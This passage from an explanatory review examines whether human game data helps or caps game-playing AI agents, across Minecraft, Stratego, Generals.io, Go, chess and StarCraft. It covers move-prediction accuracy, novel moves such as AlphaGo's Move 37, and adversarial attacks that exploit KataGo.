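The two results therefore don't contradict each other. Dreamer's success disproves the general claim that collecting diamonds takes human data, but not the narrower claim that standard reinforcement learning can't learn the game from scratch through a mouse and keyboard. Dreamer changed both the controls and the algorithm, so its success doesn't show which change mattered more. Running Dreamer from random weights with a mouse and keyboard would separate the two effects. Dreamer wasn't reliable even with the easier controls, and *TransDreamerV3* (2025) describes it as solving the diamond task only occasionally.

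*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that Dreamer 4, the next version of Dreamer, played Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard. It first learned from recordings of hired players and then improved by reinforcement learning inside its world model. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games and an iron one in 29%, and it found diamonds in 0.7%. The paper still calls Video PreTraining the strongest Minecraft agent in the literature for those controls. The evidence from agents that use a mouse and keyboard therefore still favours human data.

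### Stratego

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Players can see where the enemy pieces are but learn what a piece is only when it fights. An agent that always makes its best move becomes predictable, so a good player has to mix strategies, including bluffs. The earlier experiments suggest that human data is useful here, since it gave AlphaStar its variety of strategies.

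Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, kept their agent, DeepNash, from narrowing without any human games. Each time it chose an action a, its reward fell by

η · log(π(a)/π_ref(a)),

where η sets the strength of the penalty, π is the current policy and π_ref is a reference policy. On average this is the KL penalty from the theory, but the reference is an earlier version of the agent itself. Once training settles, the settled policy becomes the new reference and the process repeats. Huang and colleagues later recommended the same kind of reset for language models.

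The paper illustrates this with a coin-matching game whose first reference policy plays heads 99.9% of the time. After one round, one player plays heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3%. In small games like this one, repeated rounds provably lead to an equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The first reference policy does not have to be sensible, as long as the reference keeps changing.

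DeepNash used no search. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online platform, and ranked third there. It had other kinds of human help, including rules that removed obvious mistakes during play and a consultant, former world champion Vincent de Boer.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) then presented Ataraxos, a program that played well above that level. In a 20-game series in July 2025 against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, it won 15 games, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and he knew the program would not adapt to him. *Nature* published the result in its 1 October 2026 issue, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*.

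Ataraxos also trains with a KL penalty, but its reference policy for moves picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for that piece. The penalty starts strong and weakens during training. Unlike a human reference, this policy doesn't favour moves that people like. In the Go example with three moves, a human prior gave the unusual move 0.1%, whereas a uniform prior would give it 33%.

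When Sokota and colleagues weakened the penalty too slowly, the agent's play stayed underdeveloped. When they weakened it too fast, the agent improved quickly at first, but then its play lost variety, it had little capacity left to learn, and it often became easy to exploit. The league in TStarBot-X had a similar loss of variety, which Han and colleagues addressed by adding more human replays. In Stratego, a well-timed schedule for weakening the penalty was enough to avoid the problem.

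Two more components take effect only after self-play. A belief network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces, and a search uses those guesses to test moves before each turn.

Training took 16 H100 GPUs for a week, plus four more for four days to train the belief network. It used 163 million self-play games, about a thirtieth as many as DeepNash. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) puts the cost below $8,000 and gives the researchers' estimate for DeepNash as $3 million to $4.5 million. Between 2022 and 2025, a better algorithm and a faster simulator cut the cost of learning Stratego without human games by a factor of hundreds. This is a reason for caution about ablations from 2019 and 2022, which measured what training from a random start could achieve with the methods then available.

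### Generals.io

Generals.io is one of the few games for which overlapping teams have built both an agent that started from human play and a later one that didn't. In this online strategy game, two players expand their armies across a grid, mostly out of each other's sight, until one captures the other's base.

Straka and Schmid's first agent, described in *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025), drew on a collection of 347,000 human replays. After three hours of training to imitate human play on one GPU, it could beat mediocre players, but it used a narrow range of strategies and opponents could easily exploit it. Self-play with extra shaped rewards then took it into the top 25 of the public rankings.

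In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent from random weights and rewarded it only for the result of the game. Training on the full game failed because a random policy almost never finds the enemy base. They instead placed the two bases 2 to 6 steps apart and moved them further apart in stages, until they were 17 to 28 steps apart. The agent advanced a stage when it won at least 60% of its games against an opponent that moved at random. Like Salimans and Chen's method, this starts the agent close to success, but it needs no recorded demonstration.

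After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It beat its human-trained predecessor 22–1, and its only loss came from a failed connection.

That score shows that the human replays weren't necessary. It doesn't measure the effect of human data, because the new agent also had a different network and a simulator that ran thousands of times faster on a GPU than the old one did on a CPU. The team also tried replacing the usual bonus for varied play with penalties for deviating from several hand-written policies, but saw no improvement.

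One controlled comparison in the paper tests a human hint, given as shaped rewards rather than human games. With four runs of each kind, agents with shaped rewards led those without by 150 Elo points after 24 hours and by 90 after 48. The final agent trained on roughly ten times as many frames, and Straka and colleagues expect that the lead would shrink further, but they haven't tested whether it disappears.

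### What counts as a blank slate

All of these agents began with random weights, but their designers gave them very different amounts of help.

| Agent and game | Human play used | Other human knowledge used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Explore, Montezuma's Revenge | None | Simple facts about the game, in the strongest version | Average of 666,474, best run above the human record |
| OpenAI Five, Dota 2 | Frequencies of item purchases, to vary training | Rewards, scripts, a reduced game | Beat the world champions 2–0 |
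| Dreamer, Minecraft | None | Rewards for each item, simplified controls | Occasional diamonds |
| DeepNash, Stratego | None | Rules against obvious mistakes | Third on Gravon |
| Ataraxos, Stratego | None | Search, separate networks for setup and moves | Beat a four-time champion 15–1, with 4 draws |
| Straka and colleagues' agent, Generals.io | None | Staged starting distances, chosen input features | Beat the two strongest players |

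Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that even AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which learned without human games, did not start from nothing. He treats an agent's abilities as a function of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A blank slate would have almost nothing in the first three. Both programs had tree search, which their programmers wrote. They also had convolutional layers, which apply the same pattern detector everywhere on the board, so that a shape learned in one corner carries over to another. Their programmers also gave them the rules of the game and the layout of the board.

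AlphaGo Zero used rotated and reflected boards, but AlphaZero did not do so for chess, because turning a chessboard changes the position. Marcus points out that people chose to leave them out. Fan Hui, whom AlphaGo had beaten, co-authored the AlphaGo Zero paper.

Marcus contrasts these programs with DeepMind's earlier Atari agent, which was given no rules, no search, and no game-specific representation beyond the screen, the score and the joystick moves. He suspects, without offering evidence, that DeepMind tried such an agent on Go and never reported that it failed. He infers that much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from what its designers had built in.

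Silver and colleagues admit much of this in their list of domain knowledge. They say the network's design matches the board's grid, which is why it uses convolutional layers. They do not count tree search as knowledge of Go, because it works for many games and doesn't encode which moves are good. They add that the search excluded no legal moves, not even those that fill a player's own safe spaces, which earlier programs had ruled out.

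The two sides mostly agree on the facts and disagree over whether a general method counts as innate knowledge. Marcus is right that search matters a great deal. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo Zero's network rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. *Learning to Play* still summarizes the program's achievement as "learn tabula rasa".

Whether human help limits an agent's strategy depends more on the kind of help than the amount. OpenAI Five had a reward for destroying towers and a fixed order for buying items, both of which reflect human ideas of good play. It therefore carried more human strategy than AlphaGo Zero, whose tree search and convolution don't build in human preferences about moves, although neither agent learned by imitating recorded games. General structure can still have drawbacks, since convolutional layers pass information across the board in small steps, which may be one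 reason AlphaGo Zero was slow to understand ladders.

Starting from random play also doesn't guarantee that an agent will find the best moves. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tests AlphaZero-style agents on Connect Four and Chomp, two games simple enough for an exact solver to check every move, and finds that an agent can win often and still miss the moves that perfect play requires. So if an agent that learned from human games stops improving, the human data may not be the cause.

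## Measurements of human move prediction against playing strength

If an agent keeps habits from human games, they should show in the moves it chooses. Researchers usually check this with move-prediction accuracy. They run the network, without search, on positions from recorded human games and calculate the percentage in which the person played the move the network rated most probable.

People choose different moves in the same position, so no network can predict human moves with 100% accuracy. In the earlier Go example, a network that prefers the corner move scores 70%, the highest score possible in that position, while one that prefers the odd move scores 0.1%, even though the odd move wins more games.

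Accuracy is still a good guide to strength among weak programs. In a typical Go position, a random player picks the expert's move about once in 250 tries. It loses because it misses moves that every strong player sees, such as rescuing stones that the opponent is about to capture. A program that learns these moves wins more games and agrees with experts more often.

A program that already plays better than any human can improve by correcting its remaining mistakes, which may raise its agreement with human moves, or by finding moves that people rarely play, which lowers it. Its accuracy at predicting human moves could therefore level off or fall while its strength keeps growing.

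### Imitation networks in Go

In their 2016 work on AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues found that small gains in a network's accuracy at predicting expert moves brought large gains in playing strength. They compared imitation networks of four widths at various points in training, when their accuracy was between roughly 50% and 59%. They put each network into AlphaGo and played the resulting program against the version used in the match against Fan Hui. Their final network matched 57.0% of expert moves on new positions, or 55.7% when its input was only the board and the move history. The best result from any other group at the time was 44.4%.

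Part of the reason is probably that accuracy compounds. A Go player makes about 75 moves in a game, so raising accuracy from 50% to 57% means choosing the expert's move about five more times per game, and one bad move can lose the game. The search also follows lines several moves deep. If predictions were independent, a network with 57% accuracy would predict ten expert moves in a row 3.7 times as often as one with 50%.

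Larger networks predicted moves more accurately but ran more slowly, so the search could examine fewer positions. With a fixed time per move, the most accurate network therefore doesn't necessarily make the strongest program. AlphaGo's small rollout policy matched only 24.2% of expert moves, but it took 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the full network.

These networks all learned to predict human moves, and none played at the top human level without search. Below that level, prediction accuracy and playing strength should rise together. The reinforcement-learning stage that followed trained for winning instead of prediction accuracy.

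### AlphaGo Zero on professional games

The AlphaGo Zero team tested its networks on professional games that none of them had trained on. The table also gives each network's error in predicting who won those games, measured as the average squared difference between prediction and result. A perfect prediction scores 0, and always predicting an even game scores 0.25.

| Network | Training | Professional moves matched | Error on results |
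|---|---|---|---|
| Human-trained, 20 blocks | 3 days on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks | 3 days of self-play | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | 40 days of self-play | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network matched 5.3 percentage points more human moves than the self-play network of the same size, but with search added it was by far the weaker player. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero "may be learning a strategy that is qualitatively different to human play". The accuracy figures alone are weak support for this, because a gap of that size can also separate two groups of people. The human-trained network, which had learned from amateur games on the KGS server, matched 60.4% of moves in other KGS games but 6.1 points fewer in professional games.

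The 40-block AlphaGo Zero was the strongest of the three and agreed with professionals more often than the 20-block version did, so strength and agreement can rise together even in programs that are already superhuman. But the 40-block network was twice as deep and trained on about six times as many games. A larger network may be better at picking out good moves of every kind, including the ones professionals play, and the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of longer training.

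AlphaGo Zero's self-play networks matched professionals' moves less often than the human-trained network did, but they were better at predicting who would win. Compared with always predicting an even game, the human-trained network reduced the error by 17% and the 20-block self-play network by 29%. Part of this advantage comes from training on far more games, as the Go experiments showed. The 40-block network was a stronger player than the 20-block one but slightly worse at predicting results, so this measure doesn't track strength exactly either.

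In a manuscript version of the paper, Silver and colleagues wrote that the human-trained network was better at predicting the outcomes of professional games, which contradicts their table. They probably meant professional moves, since the next sentence is about move prediction.

The team trained four network designs on the same self-play games, which allows a cleaner comparison. Adding residual layers and combining the policy and value networks into one increased playing strength by nearly equal amounts, but residual layers made the networks better at predicting professional moves, while combining the networks made them slightly worse at it.

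### How a network can match fewer moves and play better

For example, suppose a human-trained network and a self-play network face the same 100 positions from human games. In 30 of them, one move is clearly best, and the human player and both networks choose it. In 48 others, four moves are equally good, and each network happens to match the player 12 times.

In the remaining 22 positions, most people make a move that lowers their chance of winning by 4 percentage points. The person in the recorded game played this popular move 12 times, the best move 7 times and another inferior move 3 times. The human-trained network always plays the popular move, and the self-play network always plays the best one.

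| Positions | Number | Human-trained: matches | Human-trained: points lost | Self-play: matches | Self-play: points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clear move | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Four equal moves | 48 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Popular mistake | 22 | 12 | 88 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 54 | 88 | 49 | 0 |

The human-trained network matches five more human moves but loses an average of 0.88 percentage points of winning chance per move. A real self-play network would also make mistakes, but it would still be the better player if those mistakes lost less than 88 points in total.

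Earlier in training, the self-play network might have missed 10 of the 30 clear moves and lost 20 points on each. It would then have matched 39 human moves and lost an average of 2 points per move. Learning the clear moves would have raised its accuracy from 39% to 49% and improved its play. Its agreement with people can therefore rise throughout training and still end up below that of a weaker imitator.

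The same gap in accuracy could also come entirely from people's preferences among equally good moves, which a network trained on their games picks up. If the human-trained network matched the person in 17 of the 48 equal positions instead of 12, it would gain five points of accuracy without playing any better or worse. Separating preference from error requires estimating how much winning chance each move gives up, using something stronger than both networks, such as the best available program with a long search.

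AlphaGo Zero's figures also don't show that professionals go wrong on half their moves. In the example, the self-play network disagrees with the person in 51 positions, but both moves are equally good in 36 of them, and the person makes a real mistake in only 15. AlphaGo Zero's network also makes mistakes without search, so some of its disagreements with professionals must be its own errors.

### ELF OpenGo during training

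Tian and colleagues tracked how often ELF OpenGo, an open-source program that learned from random play, matched human moves as it improved. They used 1,000 professional games from 2011 to 2015, before AlphaGo influenced how professionals played. The match rate climbed quickly and settled at about 46% after 125,000 training steps, about 8% of the way through the run.

The program kept getting stronger even though its agreement with professionals' moves was flat for most of the run. After about a million steps it matched the team's earlier prototype, which was already superhuman, and by the end it was winning 60% of games against that prototype.

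Tian and colleagues infer that ELF OpenGo's later gains in strength may not have come from predicting professionals better. This is reasonable, but the overall rate of agreement can stay flat while the positions where the model agrees with professionals change. ELF OpenGo was still learning to handle ladders, which should have raised its agreement with people. If it was also abandoning some moves that professionals favour, the two effects could have cancelled out. A list of which positions matched at each stage would show whether this happened.

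ELF OpenGo became superhuman without matching more than 46% of professional moves. "ELF OpenGo: An Analysis and Open Reimplementation of AlphaZero" also takes this as a sign that supervised training on human games has limits. The evidence for that is weak, since ELF OpenGo never trained on human games, and it doesn't show how strong a program could become if it started by matching 55% or 60%.

The match rate also depended on the stage of the game. The team measured moves 1–60, 61–120 and 121–180 separately, and the rate settled at a different level for each group. They attribute this to early positions more often having many moves that are about equally good. Comparing programs therefore requires the same positions as well as the same players. ELF OpenGo's 46% and AlphaGo Zero's 49.0% come from different collections of games, so the three-point difference means little.

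### Chess players of different strengths

The Go results mostly compare programs with strong players. Maia, a chess program from 2020, allows comparisons of prediction accuracy across human skill levels. It is an open-source version of AlphaZero trained only on human games from the internet. It has nine versions, each trained on the games of players in a different rating band.

According to *Aligning superhuman AI with human behaviour* (2020), Maia correctly predicted 46% to 52% of human moves, more than Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero. Each version was most accurate on players rated close to those it had learned from. Accuracy began to drop for players above 1900, the highest level in the training data.

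Prediction accuracy depended more on similarity to the players being predicted than on playing strength. Versions of Maia trained on weaker players predicted weaker players best, even though versions trained on stronger players had better moves to copy. Stockfish and Leela are far stronger than any person, but they predicted human moves less accurately than Maia did. Maia's drop in accuracy for players rated above 1900 resembles the human-trained Go network's drop when it moved from amateur to professional games. Both networks were tested on a different group of players from the one they were trained on.

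Maia's accuracy can't be compared directly with the Go figures, because chess has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a random guess is right seven times as often as in Go. The comparison with Leela also doesn't test the effect of starting from human data, since Maia had no reinforcement learning after imitation.

In later work, researchers fine-tuned population-level models of this kind on individual players' games, which made them significantly better at predicting those players' moves. The fine-tuned models could also identify who had played a given set of moves. Players of the same rating therefore differ in consistent ways, and some of what a network learns from human games is personal style that has little to do with strength. Maia-2, from 2024, replaced the nine separate networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input.

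The KataGo project did something similar for Go. Its main network learned through self-play, and in 2024 the project released a second network trained on human games. Users can set this network to imitate a given rank, from near-beginner to top amateur, and to play openings in the style from before or after AlphaZero changed human fashions. The choice of period matters when measuring accuracy. Professionals now study the moves of Go programs, so a program may match more moves in a game from 2024 than in one from 2014 because human play has become more like the programs' play.

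The 2021 work on KL-regularized search varied how closely a search follows a policy learned from human games. In chess and Go, some settings both played better than the imitation policy and predicted human moves more accurately. People look ahead when they play, so some search makes the program more like them as well as stronger. When the search is held less closely to the human policy, it departs further from human choices. A program that moves away from its imitation policy may therefore become more human-like at first.

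### What accuracy can show about a ceiling

An agent's move-prediction accuracy, measured during or after training, does not show whether the agent started from human data. The AlphaGo Zero networks and ELF OpenGo started from random weights and came to match professionals' moves about half the time. If a program that started from human data had the same score, the score alone would not show which moves it had learned from that data and which it would have found anyway.

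AlphaGo Master is the obvious program to test because it started from human data and then trained with AlphaGo Zero's algorithm, but Silver and colleagues' tables of prediction results don't include it. If Master had matched, say, 54% of professional moves, compared with 51.3% for the 40-block AlphaGo Zero, that would suggest that self-play had not erased its human habits, although its handcrafted features could also have contributed. It still wouldn't show that those habits made Master lose any games, because they might only have affected choices between equally good moves.

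Equal prediction accuracy wouldn't rule out a ceiling either. A Go game lasts about 150 moves. If a program misses one decisive move in every game because people never play it, its accuracy differs by at most 0.7 percentage points from that of an otherwise identical program that finds the move. That is less than the difference between the 2016 networks with and without handcrafted features, but the missed move could decide most games between the two programs.

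Move-prediction accuracy would be more useful if tracked through the pair of matched runs proposed earlier for Go. If the human-started run began at 55% and drifted towards the other run's level, its initial preferences would be fading. If its accuracy stayed high, researchers could take positions where the two programs disagreed and use a long search to estimate how much worse each program's move was than the best one. Only disagreements where the human-started program chose the human move, and that move was much worse, would suggest that human data limits its strength. Even those might disappear with more training.

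Accuracy also ignores most of the information that matters for exploration, because it counts only the network's top choice. Two networks that both prefer the corner move in the Go example score the same, even if one gives the odd move a probability of 1% and the other gives it one in a million. A search like AlphaGo Zero's would soon try the odd move with the first network, but with the second it would normally stop long before trying it.

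## Records of play: which new strategies were found and which were missed

Move-prediction accuracy does not distinguish blunders from discoveries when a program's move differs from a human player's. Game records show the individual moves, and professionals have commented on which ones were new to them. Programs that started from human games and programs that started from random play both found strategies that experts had not been using, and both had blind spots.

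### Move 37 and move 78

The best-known new move in Go came from a program that started from human data. In March 2016, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on move 37, placing a stone diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge of the board. David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalled in an interview that players learn to use this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, and some players thought the operator had made a mistake. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, reprints Silver's account.

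Google wrote after the match that the move had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". It said the figure came from its data but didn't explain how it was calculated. The position had almost certainly never come up before, so the figure must be an estimate rather than a count of human moves. It is most likely the probability that AlphaGo's imitation network gave the move. That network had learned from strong amateurs, so the figure may not hold for professionals.

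The 1 in 10,000 probability is also less remarkable than it sounds. The board had about 325 empty points at that stage. If 200 of them each had that probability, a person would play one of those 200 about once every 50 moves. Move 37 was unusual because strong players came to think it was good, while nearly all such moves are bad.

AlphaGo could choose Move 37 because the prior is only one part of the score that Silver and colleagues' search gives each move. Suppose the favourite has a prior of 50%, Move 37 has 0.01%, and they look equally good at first. With an exploration constant of 1, the search first tries Move 37 after about 10,000 simulations, when the favourite has had about 5,000. If Move 37 then turns out to be better by 0.05 on the scale from −1 to +1, nearly every further simulation goes to it, and after about 5,000 more it has more visits than the favourite. AlphaGo plays the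 most-visited move, so it would pick Move 37 if the search ran somewhat longer than 15,000 simulations.

AlphaGo Zero later ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. A program a tenth as fast would run 24,000 in a minute, so a long enough search is plausible. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, infers that the move must have had a very high action value to overcome its low prior, but by the calculation above, a modest advantage is enough if the search is long. That advantage had to come from the value network and the rollouts. The value network had learned from the program's own games, so reinforcement learning probably contributed much of the advantage that outweighed the human prior.

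Silver credits the move with winning the game. An Younggil, a professional who commented on the match, called Lee's answer "exquisite" and thought control changed hands several times before the endgame. AlphaGo's win is therefore weak evidence of how good the move was.

The human prior may have caused AlphaGo's only loss, in game four. Google gives Lee's move 78, which led to the loss, the same 1-in-10,000 chance of being played as move 37. AlphaGo's search uses the prior to anticipate the opponent's replies as well as to choose its own moves. If AlphaGo had spent 5,000 simulations on the position Lee was about to face, it would probably never have tried his reply. Move 37 was easier to find because it was at the root, where every simulation begins. Google's account includes no search statistics for game four, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

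### AlphaGo Master's openings

AlphaGo Master also started from human data. Fortune (2017) reported that it played its 60 online games under the names Magister and Master, and that it beat Ke Jie, the reigning world champion. Its most surprising opening idea was the early 3-3 invasion.

Go players often claim a corner with a stone on the 4-4 point, four lines from each edge. The opponent can invade at the 3-3 point and take the corner, but the first player gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. Lin (2017), in *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof*, writes that players would once have ridiculed this invasion against a lone 4-4 stone because they thought the wall was worth far more than the corner.

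AGA E-Journal (2017), the American Go Association's newsletter, quotes the professional Michael Redmond as saying that AlphaGo invaded early in just two of the 60 games, but that this shocked professionals. Redmond counted about 40 early invasions in a later series of 50 games that AlphaGo played against itself. AlphaGo had twice as many chances per game in that series because it played both sides, but the rate per player was still about 12 times higher. Either the program's preferences had changed or its human opponents had given it fewer suitable positions.

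In another game, AlphaGo played six stones in a row along the second line, which gave it only 4 points of territory and gave White strength and influence. DeepMind (2017) explained that the stones kept White's groups apart and that AlphaGo then gradually wore down White's influence. DeepMind added that most players would have rejected these moves at once.

Starting from human data therefore didn't stop Master from playing openings that experts had dismissed. But the 3-3 invasion was an old move with a standard follow-up sequence. Professionals used it only when they saw nothing better, and Master's main innovation was to play it early. Its human data would have contained many 3-3 invasions, so reinforcement learning could try a known move earlier than usual. An idea unlike anything in human games would be harder to find.

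Professionals soon copied the idea. DeepMind (2017) reported that Ke Jie opened with a 3-3 stone in his May 2017 match against AlphaGo.

### Other agents with a human prior

Professionals' comments on AlphaStar were mixed. Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz each lost 5–0 in its first matches against professionals in late 2018. Wünsch told DeepMind that the agent had shown him strategies he hadn't thought of before, while Komincz was surprised by its "very human style". When a later version reached the top league, Diego Schwimer, another professional, told DeepMind its play was "unimaginably unusual". Wünsch said this version's control didn't feel superhuman, and Komincz could still spot weaknesses.

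All three people quoted had advised the project, and DeepMind chose which of their remarks to publish. Nobody counted how many of AlphaStar's build orders were missing from the human replays, so the remarks can't show how far AlphaStar's play differed from the replays.

In the league that trained an earlier version of AlphaStar, agents first favoured risky early attacks, such as quick rushes with Photon Cannons. Later agents dropped these for other strategies, such as putting more workers than usual at one base, or sacrificing two flying units called Oracles to disrupt the opponent's economy. The agent still averaged about 280 actions a minute, compared with 390 for Komincz. DeepMind attributes this slower pace partly to the agent's having learned from human replays.

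In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control European powers, move their units at the same time, and succeed mostly by cooperating. Diplodocus, an agent from Meta, plays a version without conversation. Its training drew heavily on human games and penalized departures from human play, but it still found strategies that experienced players avoid. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on a related agent, told Dharna and colleagues that Diplodocus played Germany, traditionally an army power, with mostly fleets. This left its border with France weak, yet most French players didn't attack because they saw no threat in a German navy. In another game, as England, it abandoned its entire homeland, took it back later, and finished in a very strong position.

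Zijlstra adopted some of these ideas but still avoids the full German opening because he finds it uncomfortably risky. Dharna and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning optimizes the average result, while people also try to avoid disasters. If so, a human prior would tend to undervalue strategies that do well on average but sometimes fail badly, and Diplodocus shows that training can overcome this bias.

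### Corner sequences and ladders in AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and learned openings only from its own games. Silver and colleagues tracked its progress by looking at the joseki it played, the standard sequences that professionals play in the corners.

| Hours of training | What the self-play games looked like |
|---|---|
| 3 | Greedy attempts to capture stones, like a human beginner |
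| 10 | A weak corner move was the most common choice |
| 19 | Signs of understanding territory, influence and which groups can survive |
| 47 | A 3-3 invasion was the most common corner sequence |
| 70 | Balanced games with several fights at once |

"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" shows five human joseki that appeared during AlphaGo Zero's training. At 47 hours, the program was already superhuman, having overtaken AlphaGo Lee, but its favourite corner sequence was still a 3-3 sequence that professionals commonly played. It later came to prefer new variations, including one that replaced this sequence.

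Silver went further in his interview, saying that the program discovered all the joseki that humans played. The paper supports this for only five sequences, and dates each one by its first appearance in self-play. Over millions of games, a sequence could appear once by chance, so its first appearance alone doesn't show that the program had learned it. The paper's counts of how often each sequence appeared are better evidence of learning.

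AlphaGo Zero's late understanding of ladders shows that it learned in a different order from people. A ladder is simple for a person because each move forces the next and the zigzag is easy to follow by eye, but a search has to work through a line dozens of moves long. Human data would probably have saved time here, because human games contain many examples of players avoiding losing ladders that a program could learn from even if it couldn't calculate them. The delay did no obvious lasting harm, since AlphaGo Zero was the stronger program by the end of training.

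Master, which started from human data, and AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play, both adopted the 3-3 invasion. This suggests that the invasion is a good strategy that strong training tends to find.

A human prior might have suppressed one strategy used by the poker program Libratus, which beat top professionals in 2017. Libratus worked out its basic strategy by playing against itself, and it sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of only $100 or $200. Noam Brown, one of its creators, recalled in an interview that top players had ignored such bets because they associated them with bad players. A network that imitated top players would have given these bets a very low probability. Copying them from weak players wouldn't have helped either, because they work only with the right balance of strong hands and bluffs. High-stakes players now use them much more often.

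### AlphaZero's chess concepts

AlphaZero learned chess from random play and rediscovered much of what people knew. DeepMind's 2017 paper on the program examined the 12 openings most common in an online database of human games. AlphaZero had found all of them and played each one frequently at some stage of training. In their 2019 book *Game Changer*, Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan write that its mature play stood out for often pushing the pawn on the edge of the board far towards the enemy king and for giving up material for long-lasting activity. Human masters knew both ideas but used them less.

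In their 2022 paper *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tested whether AlphaZero's network represents human chess concepts. These included material, king safety and mobility, mostly as the chess engine Stockfish defines them. At many points during training, they recorded the activity in each layer for many positions and fitted a simple linear model to predict each concept's value from it. An accurate prediction means that the layer contains the information in an easily usable form.

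AlphaZero's network came to represent many human chess concepts, and much of the change happened between roughly 10,000 and 30,000 steps into a million-step training run. Kramnik compared versions of the program and judged that it first learned what the pieces are worth, then the importance of king safety, then which attacks would succeed. AlphaZero began with all first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down, whereas nearly all early recorded human games began by advancing the king's pawn and players later broadened their choices.

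This method can only find concepts that people have already defined. Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for new ones in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, which appeared in 2023. They started from positions where AlphaZero's search preferred one line of play to another, and looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that separated the better line from the worse one. Each such direction was a candidate concept. They then applied two tests:

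- They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that strongly expressed the concept. If it didn't then choose better moves in new positions, they dropped the concept.
- They checked whether activity from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the direction better than activity from human games could. If not, they dropped the concept as already familiar to people.

Finally, four grandmasters each solved a set of puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better the second time. The sample was small and each player served as their own baseline, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle.

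Neither study included a network that started from human data. Schut and colleagues' novelty test would be a good way to compare such a network with AlphaZero, because it does not rely on experts to notice unfamiliar ideas. If the network, after self-play, produced far fewer concepts that passed the test than AlphaZero did, that would be better evidence that human data sets a ceiling than any single game.

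### A weakness that self-play left in Go programs

Self-play also missed a weakness that amateurs can learn to exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the open-source Go program that began from random play. KataGo's weights stayed fixed while the attacker practised against it, and the attacker's search used KataGo's network to predict its replies. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was a poor Go player in general and amateurs could beat it.

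The attacker gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a closed loop around a small group of the attacker's, then slowly surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo rates the loop as safe until it is too late, and loses so many stones that it loses the game. People can carry out the attack without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on an online server.

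Self-play missed this attack because both players misjudged the loop in the same way. Surrounding the loop takes many moves that seem pointless if the loop is safe, so a network that evaluates it as safe rarely plays them. If, for illustration, the attack needed ten such moves and the network played each with probability 5%, the whole sequence would appear about once in 10^13 games. AlphaGo Zero's longer run had 29 million. Without games in which the loop dies, training doesn't correct the error. A stronger player of the same kind would usually have the same problem, because it would also predict that the attack fails. AlphaStar's training included exploiter agents to find this sort of weakness, but the Go programs had no equivalent.

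KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its training. This helped against the original attacker, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues found that an attacker could beat the updated program after further training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: training on hand-made positions, alternating repeatedly between training attackers and training defenders, and replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Some of these stopped the earlier attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with other versions of the loop. Since the vision transformer was also beaten, convolution doesn't seem to be the whole cause.

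Starting from human games might not have prevented the weakness, because people seldom build such loops and a network trained on their games would see few examples. Human players habitually count whether a group can escape, but a database of their moves doesn't directly supply that habit. Move 78 shows that a human-trained prior can also create blind spots. The original attack won a small share of games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without any training against them, but both of these had also started from random play. Outsiders can't test AlphaGo Master, which started from human games, because DeepMind never released it.

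### Why the records can't show what caused a discovery

AlphaGo made about 500 moves in its match against Lee, of which Move 37 is the best remembered. Nobody has published a count of the other moves that were both unlikely for a person and better than the human choice, or a matching count for a program that started from random play. Without these counts, a famous move like Move 37 shows that a program that started from human data can find something new, but not whether it found more or fewer new things than it would have without that data.

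A missing strategy is just as hard to interpret. Vinyals and colleagues used human data to keep many kinds of play in AlphaStar's training. If AlphaStar never used some plan, the human prior may have made it less likely, it may have done poorly in the league, or training may have stopped too early. Programs trained without human data can also miss strategies for years, as KataGo did.

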